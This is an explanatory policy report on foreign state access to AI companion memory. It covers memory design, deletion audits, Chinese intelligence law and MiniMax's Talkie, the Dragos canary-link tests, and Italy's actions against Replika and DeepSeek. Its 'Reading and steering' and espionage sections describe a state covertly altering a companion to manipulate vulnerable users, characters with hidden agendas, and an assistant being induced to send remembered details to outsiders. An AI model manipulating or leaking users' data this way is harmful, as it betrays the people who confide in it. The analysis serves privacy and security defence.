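# Foreign jurisdiction over AI companions that store long-term conversational memory

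## What an AI companion stores and how a foreign state can obtain it

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, partner, confidant or kind of therapist. Companions keep a record of past conversations so that each new one can carry on from the last, and that record is nearly always on servers that a company runs. The company must obey the state where it has its headquarters, and usually several others where it has offices or staff. Some of those states are foreign to the user, as when an American confides in a Chinese-owned app or a German confides in ChatGPT. Foreign jurisdiction over AI companions is such a state's legal power over the record and the software.

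Legislators have not settled what counts as a companion. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing by Dominique Greene-Sanders, compares definitions from several US bills. The CHAT Act would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, which would probably exclude a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The Senate committee version of the GUARD Act defines companions by their behaviour, and would cover a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship" with the user. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) describes both dedicated platforms, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general models that people turn into companions by giving them a persona and a memory. The wider definition is more useful for questions of jurisdiction, because a court order can cover a transcript however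 the product is marketed.

Greene-Sanders cites a 2026 survey in which one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and one in 25 for companionship. Greene-Sanders also puts downloads of dedicated companion apps at 220 million worldwide by July 2025. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. Several found it easier to confide in the bot than in people they knew, because it would not judge them. They also held some things back with the company in mind, but many felt they had no real say over what it did with what they did share.

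A companion's long-term memory is whatever the service keeps about a user between conversations. It includes the stored transcripts and a profile of short facts, summaries and inferences that software derives from the transcripts and reuses in later chats.

### One message, from the phone to the profile

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that she stopped taking her tablets when Mark moved out and that nobody at work knows. Companies do not publish the full design of their memory systems, and the designs differ, but their basic outline is much the same.

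The app sends each message to the company's server over an encrypted connection. The server decrypts it, because the language model needs plain text, and saves both the message and the reply under the user's account. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. Google's Gemini assistant keeps them for 18 months by default, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Many smaller services forward the text to another company that runs the model. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of 25 Android therapy and life-coaching apps, reports that 56 per cent disclose sending user data to outside AI providers, so a second company may hold a copy from the start.

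Software, usually a language model, then extracts short entries from the transcript, such as "stopped medication after separating from Mark" or "hides personal problems from colleagues". It may also record an inference that the user never stated, for example that she is depressed. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, wrote entries during the conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming*, announced in June 2026, describes its replacement, a background process first introduced in April 2025 that synthesises a profile from many past chats without being asked. Feng and colleagues compared the code of four open-source companions with that of four open-source assistants and found that the companions more often store the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship. They read the code without running it, and commercial apps may differ.

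The system then indexes each entry. A common method converts the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user writes a week later that she can't sleep again, the software computes an embedding *q* for the new message and compares it with the embedding *m* of every stored entry, typically by cosine similarity, (*q*·*m*)/(|*q*||*m*|), which approaches 1 as the two embeddings become closer in direction. It then adds the text of the few highest-scoring entries to the prompt, ahead of her message. The model itself does not retain these facts, so the software must supply them again each time they score highly.

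This design matters legally because the server must be able to turn the memory into readable text. The company can therefore fetch the entry about the tablets for a court as well as for the user's next chat.

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it. The user has to remove both, along with any file or connected app that contains the same information. OpenAI can keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" button makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less but does not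 delete the source information.

Other copies are outside the user's control. Google's staff and contractors review a sample of Gemini chats, and Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes her history. Google first disconnects them from her account, but a message that names Mark and an employer may still identify its writer. A court can also order a company to keep chats it would otherwise delete, as OpenAI told its users during a dispute with The New York Times. Text that a company has used for training leaves traces in the model that the user cannot delete. *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of network traffic from 20 popular chatbots, cites an earlier audit in which Vekaria and colleagues found AI browser extensions passing users' prompts to third-party trackers.

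### What audits have found

The software chooses far more of what enters the profile than the user does. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. Of the 2,050 memory entries in these histories, only 4 per cent followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent unprompted. A keyword search misses requests worded differently, so the true unprompted share may be a little lower. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and allowed for misspellings and four languages, still found that more than 95 per cent of entries were unprompted.

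The entries are often intimate. Dash and colleagues classed 28 per cent as personal data under the GDPR and 52 per cent as psychological information. One entry recorded that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". About a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's policy was not to store it unless asked. A language model sorted the entries and agreed with human annotators about 74 per cent of the time on the personal-data categories, so these shares are approximate. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 21 per cent of 179,057 conversations. They also found that the memory software tended to turn a passing symptom into a lasting diagnostic trait, so an official who obtained only the profile could read a diagnosis that no doctor had made.

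*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested how much of this users can see and remove on five services, including Replika. The researchers invented two people, each with about 83 personal details unusual enough that a service was unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026, scripts chatted as these people on free accounts and mentioned the details during ordinary tasks. The researchers deleted the chat history, left the memory in place, and checked which details each service still had. Then they deleted the memory too, waited 48 hours and checked again.

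| Service | Details still held after deleting chats only | Details shown on the user's memory page | Direct questions answered correctly after deleting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | none | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | none | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 0.6% |

The Replika figure in the first column follows from the five-service average of 48.9 per cent. Gemini's figure rose from zero to 2.9 per cent under trickier questioning. Storage rose when the scripts pasted in text that happened to contain a word like "remember", from 39.8 to 65.1 per cent for Copilot. In a separate trial, Gemini had access to email and disclosed remembered details to outside recipients in 31.9 per cent of attempts to make it do so.

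The last column may include ChatGPT data that was still awaiting deletion, because OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete data and the test checked after 48 hours. Whether the data was awaiting deletion would not matter to a state that served its order on the third day. Jarin and colleagues could also see only what the software would show the account holder, and a company's engineers can see more, so their figures are best taken as a minimum for what an order could reach.

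Dedicated companion apps have had less technical testing, and most of what researchers know comes from the companies' own declarations. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores and examined 30, favoring popular ones. They located privacy policies for 27. Nineteen of these policies state that the company collects users' interactions with the companion. Nine state that it trains AI models on what users supply, and another 14 use vaguer wording such as "improving our services". According to their Google store pages, three apps do not encrypt data in transit and five do not let users request deletion. Seven apps asked new users about sexual or romantic interests. Only one of the apps that asked about orientation or interests declared to Apple that it collects sensitive information.

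*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that two companion apps, Linky and Nomi, reserve the right to use data for "any purpose", which conflicts with the GDPR's requirement that companies specify their purposes. Such broad terms would do little to stop a company from choosing to share its records without an order.

### How large the record is

As an illustration, if a user and an AI companion together send 100 messages a day, at 40 words each, they write 4,000 words a day and 1.46 million a year. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is about 9 megabytes of text a year. Ten million such users would produce about 88 terabytes of transcripts a year.

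If each of the ten million users has a derived profile of 20 kilobytes, or about 3,300 words, the profiles together take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on one laptop drive. Over a line carrying one gigabit per second, copying the transcripts would take eight days and copying the profiles less than half an hour. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 97 hours to read one user's transcripts for a year and 13 minutes to read the profile.

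Most real users write less than the user in the example. The median donor in Zaman and Hoque's study had sent ChatGPT 427 prompts in total, against more than 18,000 a year in the example, though these were general users, and people attached to a companion probably write more. The example's profile size is, if anything, too large. Dash and colleagues found about 32 entries for each participant who had any, which would take up only a few kilobytes at one sentence each. Even if the example greatly overstates the size of the transcripts, the profiles would still be smaller, and a safeguard that watches for bulk transfers could miss them.

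### Four routes to the record

Legal compulsion is a state's power to order a person or company to hand over data, give access or change a product, often in secret. Companies acknowledge this power in their terms. Google tells European users that it will process Gemini chats to meet any "enforceable governmental request". It also says that users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland deal with Google Ireland Limited, while users everywhere else deal with the American Google LLC. How much the Irish company shields Europeans from American orders depends on the test that American courts apply.

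The test is whether a record is in a company's possession, custody or control. A company possesses what it holds, has custody of what it looks after for others, and controls records that somebody else holds but it can obtain. The location of the records alone does not decide the question. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld a contempt finding against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for refusing to give a Florida grand jury records from its branch in the Bahamas. The subpoena had gone to the bank's Miami office, and the court rejected the bank's defense based on Bahamian secrecy law.

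Courts disagree about when a company controls a document. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states requires a legal right to obtain it, and in 1999 the court declined to make an American accounting firm produce papers held by a Swiss firm in the same network. The appeals court for New York has accepted the practical ability to obtain a document as sufficient. The difference hardly matters when a companion company runs its own database, because the company has both the legal right and the practical ability to obtain the data. Cases are harder when one company in a group holds the data and the state has jurisdiction only over another.

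China's intelligence law, the American CLOUD Act and Section 702, and British orders against encryption have different rules, but all of them depend on a company or person the state can compel.

A state can also obtain the record without a legal order. It can hack the service or find the data already exposed. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files exposed by the AI service 302.ai, including more than 144,000 chat logs. Nobody confirmed that an intruder had taken the files. A state can also buy the record, directly or through a company it influences. *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that adult users' histories at Character.AI will pass to a buyer if the court approves. Finally, a state can use an insider. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo,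 a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia; he had looked up account details of the kingdom's critics.

These routes can overlap, since a state may order one of its own citizens to act as the insider. They still need separate treatment, because a company that moves its servers to another country can still leave a storage bucket open, and one that improves its security is still subject to a valid warrant.

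### Reading and steering

Reading means that a state obtains the memory, and steering means that it uses the companion to influence the user. Reading the memory of the woman with the tablets would let an official learn about her medication, about Mark, and about what she hides at work, all of which is useful for blackmail or recruitment. A steered companion might suggest, on the evenings when she is lowest, that there's no point in voting, or it might change the subject whenever she raises a topic the state dislikes.

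The legal scholar Chesterman argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026) that companions will soon hold information about what people feel, what they fear and whom they trust, and therefore about how someone might persuade them. He thinks privacy law focuses too much on what a company collected and too little on what it inferred and whether it used the inference to shape behaviour.

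A government can nevertheless read users' conversations without steering users, or steer them without reading their conversations. It can copy a database and read it without changing the product. It can also order a company to change its model's instructions and so steer users without any official seeing a chat, because the company's own software supplies the personal details. The companions that Feng and colleagues examined already have a channel for this, since their code can wake the model while the user is away and send her a message based on the relationship alone. Steering stops when the state loses control of the software, but no later law can recover data the state has already copied.

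### The protections and four questions to put to them

Governments and companies have tried several defences. A regulator can block a foreign service by ordering it to stop serving people in the regulator's territory. Data localisation keeps the data on servers in the user's own country or region. Divestiture is a legally forced sale that ends a foreign owner's control. Investment review examines foreign purchases of companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose conditions on a purchase and recommend that the president block or unwind it. Conditions on data sales restrict who may buy a record and what the buyer may do with it. American rules single out "countries of concern" such as China and Russia.

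The remaining defences are technical. One is to keep the memory on the user's phone or computer, encrypted with keys that the company does not hold. Another is confidential computing, which uses server hardware designed to stop even the operator from reading data during processing. Before sending anything to such a server, the user's device can check it through remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software the server is running.

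Four questions apply to every one of these defences:

1. Whom can the foreign state order? Compulsion needs a target, so a defence that leaves a parent company or an employee within reach leaves the power in place.
2. Could they comply? A company cannot hand over text that it has no means of decrypting.
3. Would outsiders find out? Many orders are secret, and a promise that nobody can check may already be broken.
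4. Can anyone later undo the protection? A companion's memory builds up over years, long enough for a change of owner, of government or of software.

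## Talkie: a companion app owned in Shanghai

Talkie is a companion app whose users chat by text or voice with AI-generated characters, many of them romantic. MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, launched it in 2023 and runs a separate version, Xingye, for users in mainland China. Americans who confide in Talkie are sharing personal information with a company that the Chinese state can give orders to directly, without going through a US court.

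### From the user to the owner

Talkie's App Store seller was SUBSUP Pte. Ltd., a Singapore company, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation*. SUBSUP is a subsidiary of MiniMax, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. MiniMax's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026.

Singapore's police can order SUBSUP to produce records, and Singapore's data protection law requires a company that sends personal data abroad to ensure comparable protection there. Neither rule prevents officials in Shanghai from ordering staff there to hand over records. A parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors and often runs its systems, and an official needs only one employee who can log in. MiniMax's Hong Kong listing requires it to publish accounts and announce major events,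 but those disclosures would not include a secret request from an intelligence agency.

Talkie had roughly 11 million monthly users across its app and website in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters story. It is especially popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports more than 50 million downloads from Google Play alone. It also cites company documents that put average use of Talkie and Xingye at more than 70 minutes a day per user.

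The two apps brought in over 60 per cent of MiniMax's revenue in 2024. Jordan Schneider's *The US-China AI Companion Race* (ChinaTalk) puts that year's total revenue at around $70 million, most of it from the American market, but MiniMax's prospectus gives about $30.5 million. Business customers have since become far more important (TechNode, *MiniMax’s enterprise AI and open-platform revenue jumps 703% in H1*, 2026), and MiniMax no longer reports what share of its revenue the chatbots earn. A company that earns little from an old product has less reason to spend money protecting that product's records, or to turn down an offer for them.

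No independent audit has established where Talkie's chats are stored or which staff in Shanghai can open them. MiniMax has a three-year agreement with Alibaba Cloud with a spending ceiling of $1.2 billion (TechNode, *MiniMax raises Alibaba Cloud spending ceiling to $1.2 billion*, 2026). But Alibaba Cloud runs data centres in Singapore, Germany and the United States as well as in China, so the contract doesn't show where the chats are stored. A privacy policy can name a storage country, but it can't show who has access to the data, and the company can amend it. A prospectus describes financial risks to investors, which for a mainland company means fines, security reviews and limits on moving data out of China. Secret cooperation with an intelligence agency wouldn't cost shareholders money unless it became public, so a prospectus may not mention it.

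### What Chinese law requires

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, in force since June 2017, obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "according to law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for the help they need, though the Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "demand". Article 8 requires the agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases, but the law does not specify whether simply refusing to help counts as obstruction.

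Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law obliges organisations and individuals to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures, which do not involve an independent judge. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, also forbids people from refusing to give state security officers information about suspected spying.

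None of these provisions exempts records about foreigners. China's Personal Information Protection Law protects foreigners when a company handles their data inside China, but where the law requires secrecy, it lets state agencies handle their data without telling them. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids companies to give foreign courts or police data stored in mainland China without official approval, so an American judge might find it harder than a Chinese official would to get a Talkie transcript held in Shanghai.

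### Whether MiniMax could refuse

Lawyers have disagreed about Article 7 since it took effect, mostly in the context of Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker. In Lawfare in 2017, Murray Scot Tanner argued that the article gave companies and citizens active duties to help with intelligence work, whereas earlier laws had been mostly defensive. In 2019 the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling went further and concluded that the law could apply to every company in a Chinese group, including foreign subsidiaries, and to Chinese citizens living abroad. If that is right, SUBSUP's registration in Singapore does not legally protect it from Article 7.

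Two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun gave the narrow reading in a declaration that Huawei submitted to the US Federal Communications Commission in 2018. They argued that Chinese law gave the state no power to make Huawei plant back doors in its equipment and did not reach the company's subsidiaries abroad. They relied on the phrase "according to law" and on the safeguards in Article 8. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that the wording hardly matters, because a company that refused would have no independent court to go to. Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center thinks that foreign commentators read too much into Article 7, which is a general statement of duty, but he doesn't conclude that Chinese companies are free to refuse.

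Clarke's point is the better guide to what would happen in Shanghai, because MiniMax depends on official goodwill in matters well beyond its data. In October 2026, the company told the Hong Kong exchange that it had completed the commerce ministry registration it needed to open-source its models and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports the same clearance for MiniMax's rival DeepSeek. A company that needs such approvals has reasons to cooperate with the government beyond any requirement in intelligence law.

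Chinese authorities have obtained user data from internet companies in earlier cases. In 2005 a court in Changsha sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison, partly on the basis of account information from Yahoo. The verdict named Yahoo's Hong Kong company as the source. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner later concluded that the disclosure took place on the mainland under a mainland order, and found no breach of Hong Kong law. Outsiders learned of the disclosure only because campaigners published the verdict.

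In the other case, American prosecutors in 2020 charged Xinjiang Jin, a China-based employee of the American-owned video company Zoom, with disrupting online meetings that commemorated the Tiananmen Square massacre. They alleged that Jin had also passed user details to Chinese officials. Zoom acknowledged that the employee had shared data with the authorities, including data on fewer than ten users outside China. The case suggests that a company's staff can matter as much as its nationality.

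### The espionage argument

Schneider argues that companions will become the most important intelligence battleground of the century. A state with access to them could search a whole population for people with secrets and grievances, approach each one on the right day, and influence how everyone else votes. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit that works on technology and national security, makes a similar case, summarised in CALO News' *What AI Companions Mean for National Security*. It says companions gain users' trust through constant agreement, "confessions" that invite the user to confess in return, and a false sense of privacy.

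The argument needs several things to go right for the intelligence agency, and they are not equally likely.

A language model could be used to search Talkie's user data for people with security clearances. Suppose three million of Talkie's monthly users are American adults. About 1.5 per cent of American adults hold or are eligible for a clearance, but Talkie probably attracts fewer of them. At a tenth of that rate, there would be 4,500 among its users. If each user has a derived profile of 3,300 words, a model priced at 30 cents per million tokens (word fragments) could read all three million profiles for about $4,000. If it caught 90 per cent of the 4,500 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would list about 4,000 people correctly and 30,000 by mistake, so about one name in eight would be right.

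That is still a useful list for a state that can check it against other records. American officials blamed China for stealing background-check files on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, a theft discovered in 2015. Matching would be harder when a Talkie account doesn't carry a real name, which it need not. Many chats are also fiction, so a user who tells a character that she works for the CIA may be role-playing, and software that builds profiles from chats could record the claim as fact.

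Sexual role-play and confessions are obvious material for blackmail. But in a study for a Defense Department research centre, Katherine Herbig looked at Americans caught spying since 1947 and found that coercion was one of the rarer motives, well behind money, divided loyalties and disgruntlement. This weakens the blackmail step but supports the argument as a whole, because people tell companions about their debts and their resentment at work.

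**Recruitment.** Chinese intelligence already recruits online. In 2017 it contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with money troubles, through LinkedIn, and an American jury convicted him of espionage the following year. A companion's memory would make it easier to choose such targets. Nobody has documented a companion trying to recruit someone itself, and a chatbot that asked for classified documents would leave evidence of the request on the target's phone.

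Researchers could detect a political slant across all of Talkie's characters by running scripted accounts and comparing the answers, but they would probably miss persuasion tailored to a few hundred selected users. Users could also be steered without MiniMax's involvement, because Talkie lets users create characters. An intelligence officer of any country could publish a character with a hidden agenda, and banning Chinese owners would not prevent it.

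Schneider and the Special Competitive Studies Project both want American intelligence to use companions too. They evidently believe the method would work, but they offer only forecasts and analogies as evidence, and neither describes a case of a state using it.

### What is on the public record

No public case shows the Chinese state obtaining Talkie's chats, by legal order or otherwise. The lack of a case is weak evidence either way, because Article 7 requires secrecy and a company that had complied would look the same from outside as one that had never received a request.

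Authorities elsewhere have read people's chats with AI companions. In 2023 a British court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, after hearing messages he had exchanged with a companion on Replika. Police usually take such messages from a suspect's own devices, so the case is not clear evidence that a companion company was ordered to hand them over. OpenAI has given American authorities data about ChatGPT users in response to legal process.

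In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused MiniMax and five other firms of copying the abilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The accusation concerns answers that the firms extracted from American chatbots, not what Talkie's users write. It is also a much weaker claim to say that the Chinese government likely knew about the copying than to say that it directed it.

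### Apple removes Talkie

In late November 2026 Apple removed Talkie from the App Store worldwide, citing sexual content. The Australian broadcaster ABC and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, had asked Apple for comment on their joint investigation. Parents in Australia and the United States had told the reporters about sexual and abusive conversations between their children and Talkie's characters. The app was rated 18+, but users reported their own age.

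Most news reports date the removal to 25 November. Faisal cites a tracking service that recorded the app disappearing on 17 and 18 November from all 51 national stores that carried it, which would fit with Apple acting when the reporters first contacted the company.

Apple removed Talkie for reasons unrelated to Chinese access to data, but the removal shows how little a ban limited to app stores would achieve. Copies already on iPhones kept working, and Talkie remained available on the web and on Google Play. Apple's decision did not require MiniMax to delete any chats.

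### The links that somebody opened

The second incident involved the models that MiniMax sells to software developers. HD Moore, chief research officer of the American security company Dragos, described the research on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Over several months, the Dragos team sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake login details. If a person or program opened the address or tried the login, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

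Dragos found signs of breaches at three providers, which it didn't name. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it separately described a Chinese lab whose systems had opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They had done so for about two-thirds of the prompts that the researchers had marked for no data collection or "zero data retention", an instruction not to keep the text after answering. Reuters identified the lab as MiniMax on 26 November.

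The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) summarises the Reuters report. The links were typically opened two or three days after the researchers sent them. One link turned up weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace messaging service, and was opened by devices in Beijing and Shanghai. The researchers also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region but could not confirm that anyone there had opened a link. After visits to the links stopped on 22 October, the researchers recorded attempts to download private code that their prompts had mentioned.

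MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and opened some automatically. It said it had disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed, deleted the addresses and found no sign that anyone outside the company had received full prompts or replies. The mechanism would explain the automatic visits but doesn't obviously explain the Feishu channel or the attempted downloads, on which the company did not comment. Many Chinese firms use Feishu, so the channel could have belonged to staff looking into a suspicious link, to a contractor or to an intruder. No evidence connects any of this to a government.

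OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many model providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it dropped three providers, which it did not name, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 entry points to models, some only as a precaution. The Dragos tests also recorded large American providers returning to open addresses, so the practice is not limited to Chinese firms.

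Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) stresses that nobody has established a technical connection between this affair and Talkie. The affair is relevant to companion apps because a promise not to keep data failed for months before outsiders noticed. Researchers could plant similar links in companion chats, but this would detect only people and programs that open them, not an official who received a copy of a database and read it.

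### China's own rules for companions

China has regulated AI companions more strictly than most countries. Its new rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, ban intimate relationships between companions and minors and order platforms to limit emotional dependency. ByteDance and Alibaba switched off some humanlike features in response, and many Chinese users who had grown attached to their characters protested. Mollie Feng (2026) writes in *What to Know About China’s First AI Companion Rules* that the rules point to a gap in how the United States regulates chatbots.

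The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 covered only services offered to the public within mainland China, as do China's 2023 measures on generative AI. As worded, the rules apply to Xingye but not to Talkie, and The Express Tribune also describes them as a crackdown on domestic apps. A teenager in Shanghai would therefore have protections against MiniMax that one in Manila lacks.

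Extending the rules abroad would not stop the Chinese state from obtaining users' conversations. The draft let users delete their chat history and barred companies from passing conversations to third parties, except where the user agreed or other laws provided otherwise. The intelligence and data security laws fall under the second exception. The 2023 measures similarly forbid providers to hand over users' records "unlawfully", so providers could still comply with a lawful order.

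### What a ban would change

Schneider wants Washington to ban all Chinese AI firms from selling companions in the United States. The Special Competitive Studies Project would ban companions from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and make app stores label where each app was developed. Others favour a standing interagency review that would judge apps one by one.

A ban that covered the web as well as the app stores would stop most new American conversations from reaching MiniMax. This would protect future chats better than any promise about servers, because China could order the company to hand over chats wherever it stored them. But MiniMax would still hold the old transcripts and could still comply with an order for them, and American regulators would have less leverage over a company that no longer did business in their country. A ban would therefore protect users more if it came with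 a deletion order and a deadline, although outsiders would struggle to confirm that MiniMax had complied.

Regulators would also have to decide which apps count as Chinese. A label based on the seller's address would have listed Talkie as Singaporean. Schneider calls CrushOn.AI, a sexual chatbot site, Chinese because former ByteDance staff founded it, but that is weak evidence of who owns it now or where its data is. An American companion app can send every message to a model that MiniMax runs in China. If the app's developer instead runs MiniMax's open model on American servers, MiniMax receives nothing, so a rule about where the text goes would protect users better than a rule about who made the model.

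## Replika and DeepSeek in Italy: blocking a foreign service

A regulator has no say over Chinese intelligence law or American warrants, but it can order a foreign service to stop serving people in the regulator's country. Foreign officials cannot obtain messages that users there never send. Apple's removal of Talkie had some of this effect, for unrelated reasons. Italy's data protection authority issued such orders against Replika, an American companion, in 2023 and DeepSeek, a Chinese general assistant, in 2025. Replika's maker complied and then negotiated its return. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it and kept its website open to Italians.

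### Replika: an order about children

Luka, a company in San Francisco, offers the chatbot Replika as a friend, romantic partner, therapist or mentor. On 2 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order relied on Article 58 of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not check ages or stop when users revealed that they were children, and its replies could be sexually explicit.

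Luka cut off access to the app and website from Italy, and in June the authority suspended the order on six conditions. The final decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), lists Luka's violations as of February 2023. Luka had no age check, and its privacy policy did not give a legal basis for each use of people's data, including the development of its model. The policy was only in English, did not explain how long Luka kept chats and did not make clear that the service was for adults. The authority fined Luka €5 million, according to Garante Privacy's *AI*, a press statement of May 2025 that also announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka appealed, and in May 2026 the authority still marked the appeal as pending.

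Luka added a birth-date check to Replika for new users and a 24-hour wait before anyone who failed it could try again. It promised Italians a free version and a paid one with romantic but no sexual content, and it gave users a way to flag bad replies. But in 2025 the authority found that a child could get around the wait by opening a private browser window and entering another email address, even one that didn't exist. A child who had lied about their age could later correct it in the profile and keep using the app.

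None of this concerned the American government's access to the chats, although Luka had told the authority that it kept them in the United States, on encrypted databases hosted by Amazon. The GDPR has rules on transfers of personal data out of Europe, which the EU's highest court applied in 2020 when it examined American surveillance law and struck down a transatlantic data agreement. But the Italian authority accepted Luka's position that no transfer takes place when an Italian types directly into a service run from San Francisco. It objected that Replika's policy misled users by asking them to consent to a transfer to the United States. A user who read in a corrected policy that there was no transfer might wrongly conclude that her chats stayed in Europe.

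Luka also claimed to have a base in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch regulator in charge of the case. It named no Dutch company and supplied no documents, so the Italian authority kept the case. Any EU regulator acting alone can ban a foreign company that has no European base, but such a company also has the least to lose by ignoring the ban.

The authority has continued to act against American AI companions over similar faults. In July 2026 it fined the maker of Character.AI €158,000 for inadequate information for users, late paperwork and weak protection of minors, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reported.

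### DeepSeek: a company that denied the law applied

DeepSeek is a general assistant, but people can use it as a companion. When officials at Italy's competition authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), it replied that it was well, asked how they were and invited them to talk about anything they liked.

On 28 January 2025, when DeepSeek's new app was at the top of Apple's download chart, Italy's data protection authority wrote to the two Chinese companies behind it to ask what data they collected, what they trained their models on and whether they stored the data on servers in China. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), the public notice of the request.

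The companies behind DeepSeek answered the next day. They said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. The authority rejected this on 30 January because the GDPR covers any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is, and Italians were using DeepSeek. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) banned the companies from processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

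Foreign storage was one of the grounds this time. The authority found that storing the data in China breached the GDPR's safeguards, in particular Article 32, which requires companies to keep personal data secure. But it covered this in a single paragraph and did not discuss what Chinese officials could demand. Its other grounds were that the companies had not properly answered its questions, had a privacy policy only in English, gave no clear legal basis for each use of data and had appointed no representative in the EU.

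The app had already disappeared from the stores. Pasquale Stanzione, the head of the authority, could not say whether his office had caused this, ThePrint reported. The website still worked, and existing users could log in.

In December 2025 the competition authority closed a separate case about whether DeepSeek warned users that its answers could be false. Its decision, AGCM (2025), records that the web chat had been open to Italians since November 2023 and that DeepSeek had withdrawn the app voluntarily. To settle the case, DeepSeek promised to show warnings and terms of use in Italian by default whenever it detected an Italian internet address. This would be the first time the site was adapted for a single country. A company that can detect Italian addresses can also block them, so DeepSeek had the means to obey the data protection order.

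One Italian authority has therefore forbidden DeepSeek to process Italians' data, while another has made DeepSeek's promises about how it will serve them binding. The data protection authority's website links no later decision to the January 2025 order, so the ban appears to be still in force, at least formally.

### Seoul and Berlin

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further by negotiating. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, though existing users could keep using the app. In April the commission reported that the app had been sending user data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It had sent the text of their prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and that it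 had stopped sending prompts there on 10 April.

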